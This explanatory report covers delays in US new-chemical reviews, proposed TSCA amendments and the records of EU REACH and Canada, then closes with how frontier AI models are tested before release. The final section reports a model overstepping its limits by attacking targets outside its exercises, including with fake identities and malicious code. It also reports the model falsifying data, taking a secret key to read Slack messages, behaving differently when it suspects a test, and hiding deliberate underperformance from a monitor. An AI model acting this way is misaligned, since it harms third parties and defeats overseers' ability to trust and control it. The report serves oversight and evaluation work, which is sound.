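Richard Engler, who worked at EPA for 17 years and is now at Bergeson & Campbell, put the industry's case in the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026). He accepted that poor submissions, limited resources and EPA errors cause delays. But he blamed EPA's interpretation of two phrases in the law, and denied that missing data is the main problem.

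One phrase is "may present an unreasonable risk." Engler said EPA restricts nearly every chemical unless it has low hazard for both health and the environment, even if people are unlikely to be exposed. His examples included biodegradable ingredients safe enough for EPA's own list of safer products. The other phrase is "reasonably foreseen." EPA has to consider both the company's intended uses for the chemical and other uses the agency can reasonably foresee. Reading the phrase broadly gives EPA more uses to assess and more reasons to impose restrictions.

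Engler would leave everyday hazards such as skin irritation, corrosion and flammability to other laws and to common sense. He pointed out that hot steel can burn people too, and nobody proposes to ban it from ovens. His point is fair for hazards that everyone knows, but people can't protect themselves from a new chemical that burns skin unless someone has found out that it does, and EPA's predictions can miss this.

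Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, countered at the same hearing that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year. She said the agency could not carry out changes to the program without more resources (National Law Review, 2026). Missing data is also a long-standing problem, as GAO's 2005 report showed.

EPA's yearly figures help to test these explanations. The last column of this table leaves out notices that companies withdrew:

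| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Decisions with no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 22% |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 22% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 77% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 66% |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 58% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 29% |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 19% |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 22% |

Engler told the Senate that EPA had taken the same strict approach across four administrations. But in 2019 and 2020 EPA cleared most chemicals without restrictions, although it may have used separate rules to limit new uses of some of them. The figures do give some support to his broader argument, because EPA completed far more reviews than it received notices in those two years. Between 2021 and 2023, as it became stricter, it received 666 notices and completed only 476 reviews.

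But strictness can't fully explain the wait. EPA also restricted most chemicals in 2017, yet it made more decisions that year than in any other. In 2024 it was about as strict as in 2023 but completed 50% more reviews. How much work EPA can do evidently matters too. The number of notices doesn't explain the wait, since companies filed less than half as many in 2024 as in 2017.

The recent staff losses didn't create the queue either. EPA already had 547 submissions under review in November 2024, before the cuts began. National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) puts the staff loss across EPA at about 20 percent but says the chemicals office gained positions when EPA reorganized its research division. The article also reports that, according to EPA's inspector general, some of the researchers moved there to help with overdue assessments.

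These additions haven't yet sped up reviews of full notices. EPA completed 135 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, partly because it spent much of the first half of the year on low-volume exemptions. The American Chemistry Council welcomed that work but complained that EPA was making progress only on the exemptions.

New chemicals most likely wait so long because Congress gave EPA a much larger job without enough people to do it, and because repeated assessments and broad readings of the law then made each review longer. EPA's readings are defensible, since "may present" is a low bar and Congress told the agency to restrict a chemical when it doesn't know enough. So even a well-run program would restrict many chemicals unless companies supplied more data.

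### Old chemicals stay on sale while their replacements wait

Strict review of new chemicals protects people from dangerous ones, but it can also prolong exposure to worse chemicals already in use. Suppose a company invents a degreaser that is less toxic than methylene chloride. The company can't sell it until EPA makes a finding, which may take years. Meanwhile, because the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's methylene chloride rule, other companies can keep selling degreasers that contain that solvent.

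Industry groups say this happens often. In August 2026 SOCMA (2026), which represents specialty chemical makers, published a survey in which 70 percent of respondents said they had canceled projects because of regulatory delays. Nearly half said the delays were slowing development of alternatives to PFAS and other advanced chemicals. At the Senate hearing, Senator Kevin Cramer described a company that labels its newest products "non-TSCA" because it plans to sell them everywhere except the United States.

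The survey came from a group campaigning to change the law, and companies with complaints are more likely to answer such surveys. The fall in notices since 2017 is better evidence that companies are bringing fewer new chemicals to the American market, but it doesn't show how much of the fall the review caused, or whether the missing chemicals were safer than the ones already in use.

New chemicals, such as GenX, often aren't safer than the ones they replace. Engler excluded PFAS from his argument and said that switching to some of the newer ones was like replacing a giant prehistoric shark with a great white. Measuring the harm the queue does would require comparing each waiting chemical with the product it would replace. EPA could do this, but outsiders rarely can because companies keep so much about their notices confidential.

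EPA could also start with chemicals that are likely to be safer than the ones they would replace. It says it generally reviews notices in the order they arrive, apart from legal deadlines and cases that need reworking. That is fair to companies, but a promising substitute for a toxic solvent may wait behind a chemical that replaces nothing harmful.

### The House and Senate drafts

EPA's authority to charge companies fees for these reviews was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the fees pay for about a quarter of the new chemicals program. According to Mondaq's *Congress and the Easter Recess*, the chemical industry hoped to amend the law as part of the renewal. Republicans in both chambers released drafts early in the year. Marrapese (2026) writes in *Proposed TSCA Amendments* that the House draft would change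 many parts of the law, while the Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would raise the standard of proof for restricting a new chemical because of its risk. EPA would generally have to find it "more likely than not" that the risk will occur, and would consider only the uses the company named in its notice. Even when EPA found a problem, the draft would allow it to issue an order ("may") rather than require it to, as present law does ("shall").

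If 100 chemicals each had a 40 percent chance of presenting an unreasonable risk, the present law would require EPA to restrict all of them, including about 60 that don't need it. Under the new standard in the House draft, EPA could not restrict any of them on grounds of risk, and about 40 harmful chemicals could go on sale without an order.

EPA also could no longer issue an order just because it lacked enough information. It would have to find as well either that harm was more likely than not or that production and exposure were substantial. This is stricter than the law before 2016, which required EPA to find only that an untested chemical "may" present a risk. The least-studied chemicals would again be among the hardest to restrict.

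Other parts of the House draft address delay more directly. EPA would have to assign staff within 10 days of receiving a notice and meet with the company within 30. No suspension could last more than 180 days, and EPA would have to explain each missed deadline in writing. It would try to give priority to chemicals that the company reasonably believes are safer substitutes, and to those that would strengthen supplies of critical materials. EPA could also exempt a chemical from review if another developed country had approved it for the same uses, and would presume the chemical was safe unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

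Giving priority to safer substitutes is a good idea, but a company's belief that its own product is safer is weak evidence. EPA would have to check the claim, at least briefly, or almost every notice could get priority.

The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Summary of "The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act"* describes a draft bill with four tiers of review, so that EPA could decide quickly on familiar types of chemicals and spend more time on novel ones. Companies could get a faster review by paying EPA-accredited outside assessors to certify their submissions. Under a "stewardship pathway," a manufacturer could assess its own chemical using EPA's methods and accept binding duties along its supply chain, and EPA would then review only the intended uses.

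The Senate draft also sets a "more likely than not" threshold for regulating risks, according to *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) on Hill Heat, a site that opposes the change.

Another part of the draft would give semiconductor makers faster review of specialty chemicals that meet strict safety requirements. David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the Senate that chip plants use these chemicals in very small amounts, mostly in closed and automated systems. If so, exposure should be low, and EPA should take that into account. But *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that EPA's approval of two of these chemicals is already being challenged by two groups, which asked the Ninth Circuit to review it in August 2026.

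Tiers are the most promising idea in either draft. They would let EPA make a finding on every chemical without doing the same amount of work on each, and they don't depend on a weaker standard of proof. Freedhoff also supported quicker reviews for chemicals that closely resemble ones EPA already knows. The paid assessors are riskier because companies would choose and pay the people who certify their products, as they did with Industrial Bio-Test. EPA would have to audit the assessors, which also takes staff.

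Freedhoff and Bergeson & Campbell disagree about whether the Senate draft would again let companies sell new chemicals before the EPA finishes reviewing them. Senator Alex Padilla worried that chemicals could win approval because an understaffed EPA had missed a deadline, and Freedhoff compared this to the 1976 law. The law firm answered that it saw no way for a company to start selling without a finished review, except through the stewardship pathway. That exception could be large if many companies qualified.

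### The fees after September 2026

Neither draft got far. Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply at the House hearing in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026). E&E News' *TSCA fix in partisan limbo ahead of Senate hearing* reports that people had expected the Senate draft to be a bipartisan alternative, but only Republicans put their names to it. Whitehouse said he would accept a simple renewal of the fees if the parties couldn't agree on anything more.

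EPA's authority to charge the fees was due to expire on September 30, but a temporary spending law that President Trump signed on September 2 extended it until December 11, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Congress put off the wider changes.

In November the Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, starting in January 2027. National Law Review wrote after the elections that the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees, partly because they bring in revenue, but probably wouldn't change the review standards. Any larger bill in the next Congress will need support from both parties, and Trump can veto it.

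## Did Europe and Canada do better?

The European Union and Canada, like the United States, began with long lists of untested chemicals, but both made more progress on them than the United States did. Europe made companies supply safety data on the chemicals they sold. Canada set a legal deadline for sorting its whole list, and officials used predictions where they had no data. But both have been much slower to restrict chemicals than to collect information about them.

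European law used to favor old chemicals much as TSCA did. It classed about 100,000 substances as "existing" because they were thought to be on the market in September 1981, and left governments to assess them. Between 1993 and October 2003, governments chose only 140 of these for risk assessment and finished few of the assessments, according to GAO's 2005 comparison of chemical laws. Europe made similarly slow progress under a similar law, so the slow American pace was not due only to American courts or politics.

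### No data, no market

In June 2007 the EU replaced this system with REACH, a regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and cannot legally sell it otherwise. Officials call this rule "no data, no market". The rule does not apply to polymers, and pesticides and medicines have their own laws.

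The data requirements grow with the volume, and each tier adds to the one before. Makers of existing chemicals had until these dates to register:

| Tonnes a year, per company | Deadline | Main health data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | November 2010 | Effects on fertility and offspring, birth defects in a second species, sometimes cancer |
| 100 to 1,000 | May 2013 | 90-day repeated-dose study, birth defects in one species |
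| 10 to 100 | May 2018 | 28-day repeated-dose study, a reproduction screen, more tests for genetic damage |
| 1 to 10 | May 2018 | Irritation, skin allergy, a single large dose, genetic damage in bacteria |

Because a chemical's volume doesn't show how hazardous it is, REACH also applied the 2010 deadline to known carcinogens and similar chemicals at one tonne or more. Makers of other chemicals had to submit data even if no official suspected a hazard. This avoided the problem that held up American test rules, which was that regulators needed evidence of risk before they could require the tests that would provide it.

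A complete file can still contain few new tests. Companies may use old studies or predict a result from similar chemicals, and they need ECHA's approval before running the longer animal studies. In the lowest tier, the maker of an existing chemical could leave out the toxicity data unless the chemical showed signs of particular danger.

The last deadline alone brought in 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* puts the total after ten years at nearly 90,000 registrations for roughly 21,500 substances. Registrations outnumber substances because several companies often sell the same one.

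### How good are the files?

When a file arrives, ECHA checks that nothing required is missing. It examines whether the studies are adequate later, in a compliance check, which many files have failed. ECHA made 183 new checks in 2016 and sent 168 requests for more information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). Food Packaging Forum (2019) reports that two rounds later, 211 of 286 registrations (74 percent) needed more information.

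These failure rates don't describe all the files, because ECHA looks for ones that seem deficient. In 2025, for instance, it concentrated on files with potential gaps, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026). Still, a study of how to improve the files, published by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2020), started from evidence that a "relevant part" of them broke the rules.

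At first ECHA had to check only 5 percent of registrations. The EU raised the requirement to 20 percent in 2019, and the agency had reached 21 percent by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra (2024). By the end of 2024 it had checked files on 3,200 substances (Bergeson & Campbell, *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*, 2025), or about 15 percent of those registered. It covered 272 substances in 2024 and 196 in 2025. At those rates, checking the remaining substances would take about 65 to 95 years.

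That calculation overstates the problem, because about half the substances are in the lower tiers, where there is less to check. ECHA also screens files quickly to decide which ones need a full check. The European Commission, which proposes and carries out EU law, promised in *Chemicals* (2019) that all registrations would get some scrutiny by 2027. ECHA has since screened every file above 100 tonnes and fully checked 34.5 percent of the substances in that group, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the agency's review.

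### Did REACH only move the bottleneck?

One objection to REACH is that it moved the bottleneck from obtaining data to checking it. ECHA's own review gives this some support, since it lists a backlog in following up failed checks. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) adds that companies update their files late and that the scientific committees are overloaded. The "no data, no market" rule requires a company to submit a file in order to sell a chemical, but a company whose file fails a check can normally keep selling while it produces the missing study, much as AMVAC kept selling DCPA in the United States.

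Data are useful even before an official checks them. Companies need the data to label their products and tell customers how to handle them, and researchers can read much of the information in ECHA's public database. The results also help predict the toxicity of similar, untested chemicals.

ECHA can also demand a missing study much more easily than EPA could under the 1976 Act. It has to show only that the file lacks something the law requires, not that the chemical may be dangerous. Between 2021 and 2025 ECHA issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 pieces of information, while EPA wrote test rules for far fewer chemicals in 33 years.

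Industry responds that companies are improving the files on their own. Its trade association says they have re-evaluated 5,833 files since 2019 (Warmington, 2025, *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report*). About 73 percent of those re-evaluated in 2024 needed new information or were about to get it. This is good evidence that companies are making an effort, but also that many files were out of date or incomplete.

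The objection is correct that checking is now the main constraint. But the United States had trouble with both steps, and a regulator that has a doubtful study can at least ask for a better one.

### From data to restrictions

European governments also choose some substances for closer evaluation, usually because of a concern such as hormone disruption. They published about 24 conclusions a year from 2021 to 2025, but about half the cases needed more data on the substances first, even though companies had already registered them.

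REACH then offers two main forms of control. ECHA can put a chemical on a list of "substances of very high concern", which had 253 entries by the end of 2025. The Commission may later require companies to get permission for each use of a listed chemical. This has worked badly for chromium(VI), which is used in metal plating. Nearly 90 percent of about 230 applications over five years were for chromium(VI), and they created a serious backlog.

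The other control is a restriction, which bans or limits particular uses across the EU. As of July 2026, the Commission had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and six more were in the final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner, said in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) that more than ten years can pass between the first steps to identify a dangerous substance and a restriction. He also complained that companies can switch to a similar, less-studied chemical.

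A restriction on a whole family of chemicals would prevent that kind of switch. In 2023 five European governments proposed a near-total ban on PFAS. In its final opinion on November 19, 2026, ECHA's economic committee supported a ban on the group with exemptions for some uses (Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026)). It had not assessed eight sectors in detail, including military and some medical uses, and recommended temporarily exempting them. The Commission now has to draft the law, and member states will vote on it. The European proposal treats PFAS as one group for regulation, whereas EPA divided them into categories for testing. The committee still had to examine individual uses to decide on exemptions.

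### What it cost, and the revision that failed

When the Commission proposed REACH in 2003, it expected companies to spend about €2.3 billion over 11 years testing and registering about 30,000 substances, or roughly €77,000 each. This forecast left out the cost of replacing chemicals that suppliers withdrew.

When Britain left the EU, about 20,000 substances on the British market already had EU registrations, and companies would have had to register them again under a separate British system. They objected to the cost, much of it for buying access to European data from the companies that held it. In March 2026 the British government proposed requiring less hazard information at registration and letting the regulator demand more where needed, according to National Law Review's *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm* (2026).

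The expense of providing data first does not seem to have stopped companies from introducing new chemicals in Europe. They registered an average of 361 new substances a year there between 2021 and 2025, while EPA received 154 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2025. The figures aren't really comparable, because REACH leaves out chemicals below a tonne and EPA counts low-volume exemptions separately.

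The Commission had promised a broad revision of REACH in 2020. Its internal review board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose one. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) says the decision appears to rule out registration for polymers, but the Commission could still demand more data on low-volume chemicals by amending the regulation's annexes, without Parliament. Industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

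The Commission may also use the annexes to deal with mixtures. REACH mostly judges each chemical alone, and one idea is to tighten each chemical's limits to account for people's exposure to others. In September it was still unclear which changes would go ahead (National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026)). In November, ministers approved a separate simplification law that changes the rules on labels, cosmetics and fertilizers and postpones new labeling rules to 2030 (The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026)).

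### How Canada sorted 23,000 substances

Canada did not ask every company for a file. Its Environmental Protection Act of 1999 gave the government seven years, until September 2006, to sort the roughly 23,000 substances on its domestic list. A substance needed further attention if it met either of two tests:

- Canadians had the greatest potential for exposure to it.
- It was toxic to people or wildlife, and it either persisted in the environment or accumulated in living things.

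The government set numerical thresholds for most of these criteria. For example, a chemical counted as persistent if at least half of it remained in water after 182 days, and as accumulating if its concentration in an aquatic animal was at least 5,000 times that in the water. When there were no measurements, officials estimated these values from the chemical's structure or from similar chemicals, so some chemicals could be sorted wrongly.

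Canada finished on time and marked about 4,300 substances, or 19 percent of the list, for assessment. About 500 of these were high priorities. The government then asked industry for information on about 200 of the most urgent, in batches, and gave companies about six months to answer. It warned them that if they sent nothing on a substance that was persistent, accumulating and toxic, it would be inclined to conclude that the substance was harmful. Under the 1976 American law, by contrast, a lack of data usually worked in the company's favor.

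The assessments considered exposure as well as hazard. According to the GAO comparison, a substance is "toxic" under Canadian law only if it is entering or may enter the environment in amounts or conditions that can cause harm, so a poison that nobody uses may not qualify. Costs can affect the choice of controls but not the finding of risk, and Canada never had to choose the "least burdensome" control.

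Canada's government aimed to deal with all 4,300 substances by 2020. By then it had assessed most of them and found several hundred harmful. The controls ranged from bans to a requirement to notify the government before starting a new use. Many of the assessments were short, especially those of little-used chemicals, and some covered whole groups of substances.

### Three measures of success

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
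|---|---|---|---|
| Data obtained | Test rules for about 200 chemicals by 2009; voluntary data on more than 2,000 | Files on about 21,500 substances, many with gaps | Measured or predicted data to sort about 23,000 |
| Decisions made | 22 risk evaluations finished and 10 chemicals regulated since 2016 | About 24 evaluations a year from 2021 to 2025; 11 restrictions since 2022 | About 4,300 priorities, most assessed by 2020 |
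| Exposure or harm reduced | No overall measure | No overall measure | No overall measure |

Europe is clearly ahead of the United States on data. Even if half of its files were seriously deficient, it would still have adequate files on more than 10,000 substances. The difference in legal duty best explains this lead, because Europe did about as badly until it changed its law.

The counts of decisions are much less comparable. A European evaluation may cover only one suspected effect, and a Canadian assessment may do little more than confirm that hardly anyone uses a chemical. An American risk evaluation covers dozens of uses, and EPA must be able to defend it in court. Canada's sorting was still an achievement because it gave every substance on the list a provisional answer, whereas EPA has formally sorted very few of the chemicals on its active Inventory.

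Europe has data on ten times as many chemicals as the United States, but the gap in restrictions is smaller. Europe has recently adopted between two and three restrictions a year, compared with about one a year in the United States since 2016. However, one European restriction can cover many chemicals, and other EU laws add their own controls. For instance, classifying a substance as a carcinogen generally bans it from cosmetics.

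The lists also cover different substances. The active American Inventory includes polymers and products made in tiny amounts, which REACH leaves out, while Canada's list began with substances in use between 1984 and 1986. Budgets are also hard to compare, because ECHA has about 600 staff but national governments do many of the evaluations and nearly all the inspections.

It is harder still to show that either system reduced exposure or harm. For example, the gap in PBDE levels between Californian and Swedish women is older than REACH, and California's strict fire standard for furniture probably explains much of it. Canada banned baby bottles made with bisphenol A in 2010, but the main American manufacturers had already begun to drop the chemical without a federal ban, so exposure from bottles fell in both countries. To credit REACH or the Canadian program with better health, researchers would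 need to measure the same chemicals in people's blood before and after a restriction, and compare the results with those from a country without one.

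## How are AI models tested before release, and which ones?

The companies that build the most powerful AI models test them before release, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. Governments and outside specialists also test some models, usually because the developer has agreed. The developer then decides whether the results are good enough to release the model, and no American law requires it to wait for official approval.

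### How a developer rates its own model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rates its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In each area, a model can reach a "High" or "Critical" level. Both levels require stronger safeguards, but neither bans release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies.

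Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most powerful released model. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI tested for this with questions about laboratory work, and set the pass marks mostly by how well experts had done:

| Test | Level suggesting High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
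|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal lowers the score even if the model knows the answer. With refusals counted as correct, Astra scored above the line on three of the four tests, and OpenAI rated it High.

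A model can be rated Critical in biology if, among other things, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI used four other tests for this ability, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, the model had to predict which mammals' cells three little-known bat coronaviruses could enter. A version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting it was difficult. The rating therefore depends heavily on the company's judgement about which tests to run and where to set the thresholds.

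Tests can also leak their answers. OpenAI retired a test in which models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. Some unfinished versions of a model had inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that only one answer was right.

### Astra's Critical rating

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real systems or, given a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

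On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. Some evaluations in 2026 had done harm outside the test setting, and OpenAI had already paused part of Astra's training for two weeks after one of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

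The evidence for the rating came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra got a perfect score on a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But its training data probably included information about some of these flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one it recalled. So OpenAI assembled 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. In tests on these, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

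OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real software and a goal, but no hints. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also gained higher privileges in a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical depends on well-protected targets, so Irregular's results alone would have left the rating in doubt. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating. Outsiders can't yet check the experiments behind it because OpenAI is withholding the product names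 until the makers can fix the flaws.

### Would Astra misuse its abilities?

A model that is good at hacking can do harm if a criminal asks it to or if it oversteps its instructions. To test for overstepping, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems that they could answer more easily by attacking a system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it.

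The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found worse behavior with a different test. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. In some cases it invented identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project to win the trust of the project's developers, so that they would accept malicious code. When the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, Astra went after outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

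The attacks involved no real system, and Astra often suspected this. The institute doesn't know how much this suspicion explains the attacks. Still, the institute found a problem that OpenAI's own test had missed, which is a good argument for using more than one tester.

A model can also look better than it is if it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo, which had only three days to test the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about it either way.

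OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with Astra doing the last step. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The rate is low, but a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such flags:

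34 ÷ 54,218 × 1,000,000 = 627

A harder problem is that a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to fail a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would fail tests deliberately on its own. But the result weakens the assumption behind capability ratings that a low score means low ability.

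### What access did outsiders get?

OpenAI gave each outside tester a different kind of access:

| Tester | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorized actions; ability to evade monitoring | Could read the model's reasoning; limited time, with some tests unfinished |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version for three days, with fast access and visible reasoning on two of them |
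| Irregular | Hacking | Closed environments without public internet access |
| SecureBio | Biology | Versions with and without safeguards, including one trained not to refuse |
| Four private red-team companies | Ways around the safeguards | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked an attempt |

None of these testers could stop the release. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided.

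The leaders attached conditions. The ordinary version of Astra refuses most advanced hacking work, but approved security professionals can apply for a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI planned to offer more widely after a trial with a small group. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, and Daybreak Blue completed 92 percent. Defenders need such demonstrations to tell which flaws are urgent, but attackers can use them too, so the risk depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks applicants.

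OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor reacts. For some requests from software developers, the monitor can only send an alert.

Stricter safeguards also block some legitimate work. SecureBio found that Astra refused 83 percent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent.

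A company can choose to stop a release because of its internal tests. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

### Testing by the US government

The American counterpart of the UK institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give it access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the center had completed more than 40 assessments by then. It looks mainly at cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

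Developers often give CAISI models with some or all of the safeguards removed, and experts from other agencies can help test them (NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*). The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But the agreements are voluntary, and Congress has never given the center a permanent legal basis. A company could still release a model that tested badly.

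President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement with an executive order on June 2, 2026. Developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order states it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval.

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework for these tests, which measure hacking ability (Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not disclose what the tests measure or when companies would start using them (Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the document was still unpublished. Keeping some test questions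 secret is reasonable because models can learn them, but it is harder to justify hiding which models the framework covers and what counts as a bad result.

### Which models does the law cover?

Lawmakers have mostly picked out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would fall just below the line:

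6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

Doubling the number of parameters would put it well above.

The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is just as capable, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. Developers don't need approval before release, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, restrict it or order it off the market.

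California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. Illinois's SB 315 also uses thresholds for computation and revenue.

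Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, so a regulator can identify the model in advance. But computation is a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model can become more capable through better training methods or by spending longer on each problem. A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has little to sell yet.

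Capability levels like OpenAI's measure the danger more directly, but somebody has to train a model before anyone can test it. OpenAI already had Astra when it found that the model might be Critical, and it had to tighten security around its own work.

### Audits and approval

Most of these laws require developers to report on their own tests. An audit goes further because someone else checks the work. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised audits by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

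Under the accord, each company keeps controls on its models, has an internal team check them, hires an outside auditor to check them again, and sets up an independent board committee to oversee the process. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and nobody can enforce it. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as the company intended, even if the company's standards are too low.

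Several proposals in Congress would let the government block a release. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would do this and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters (2026), *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

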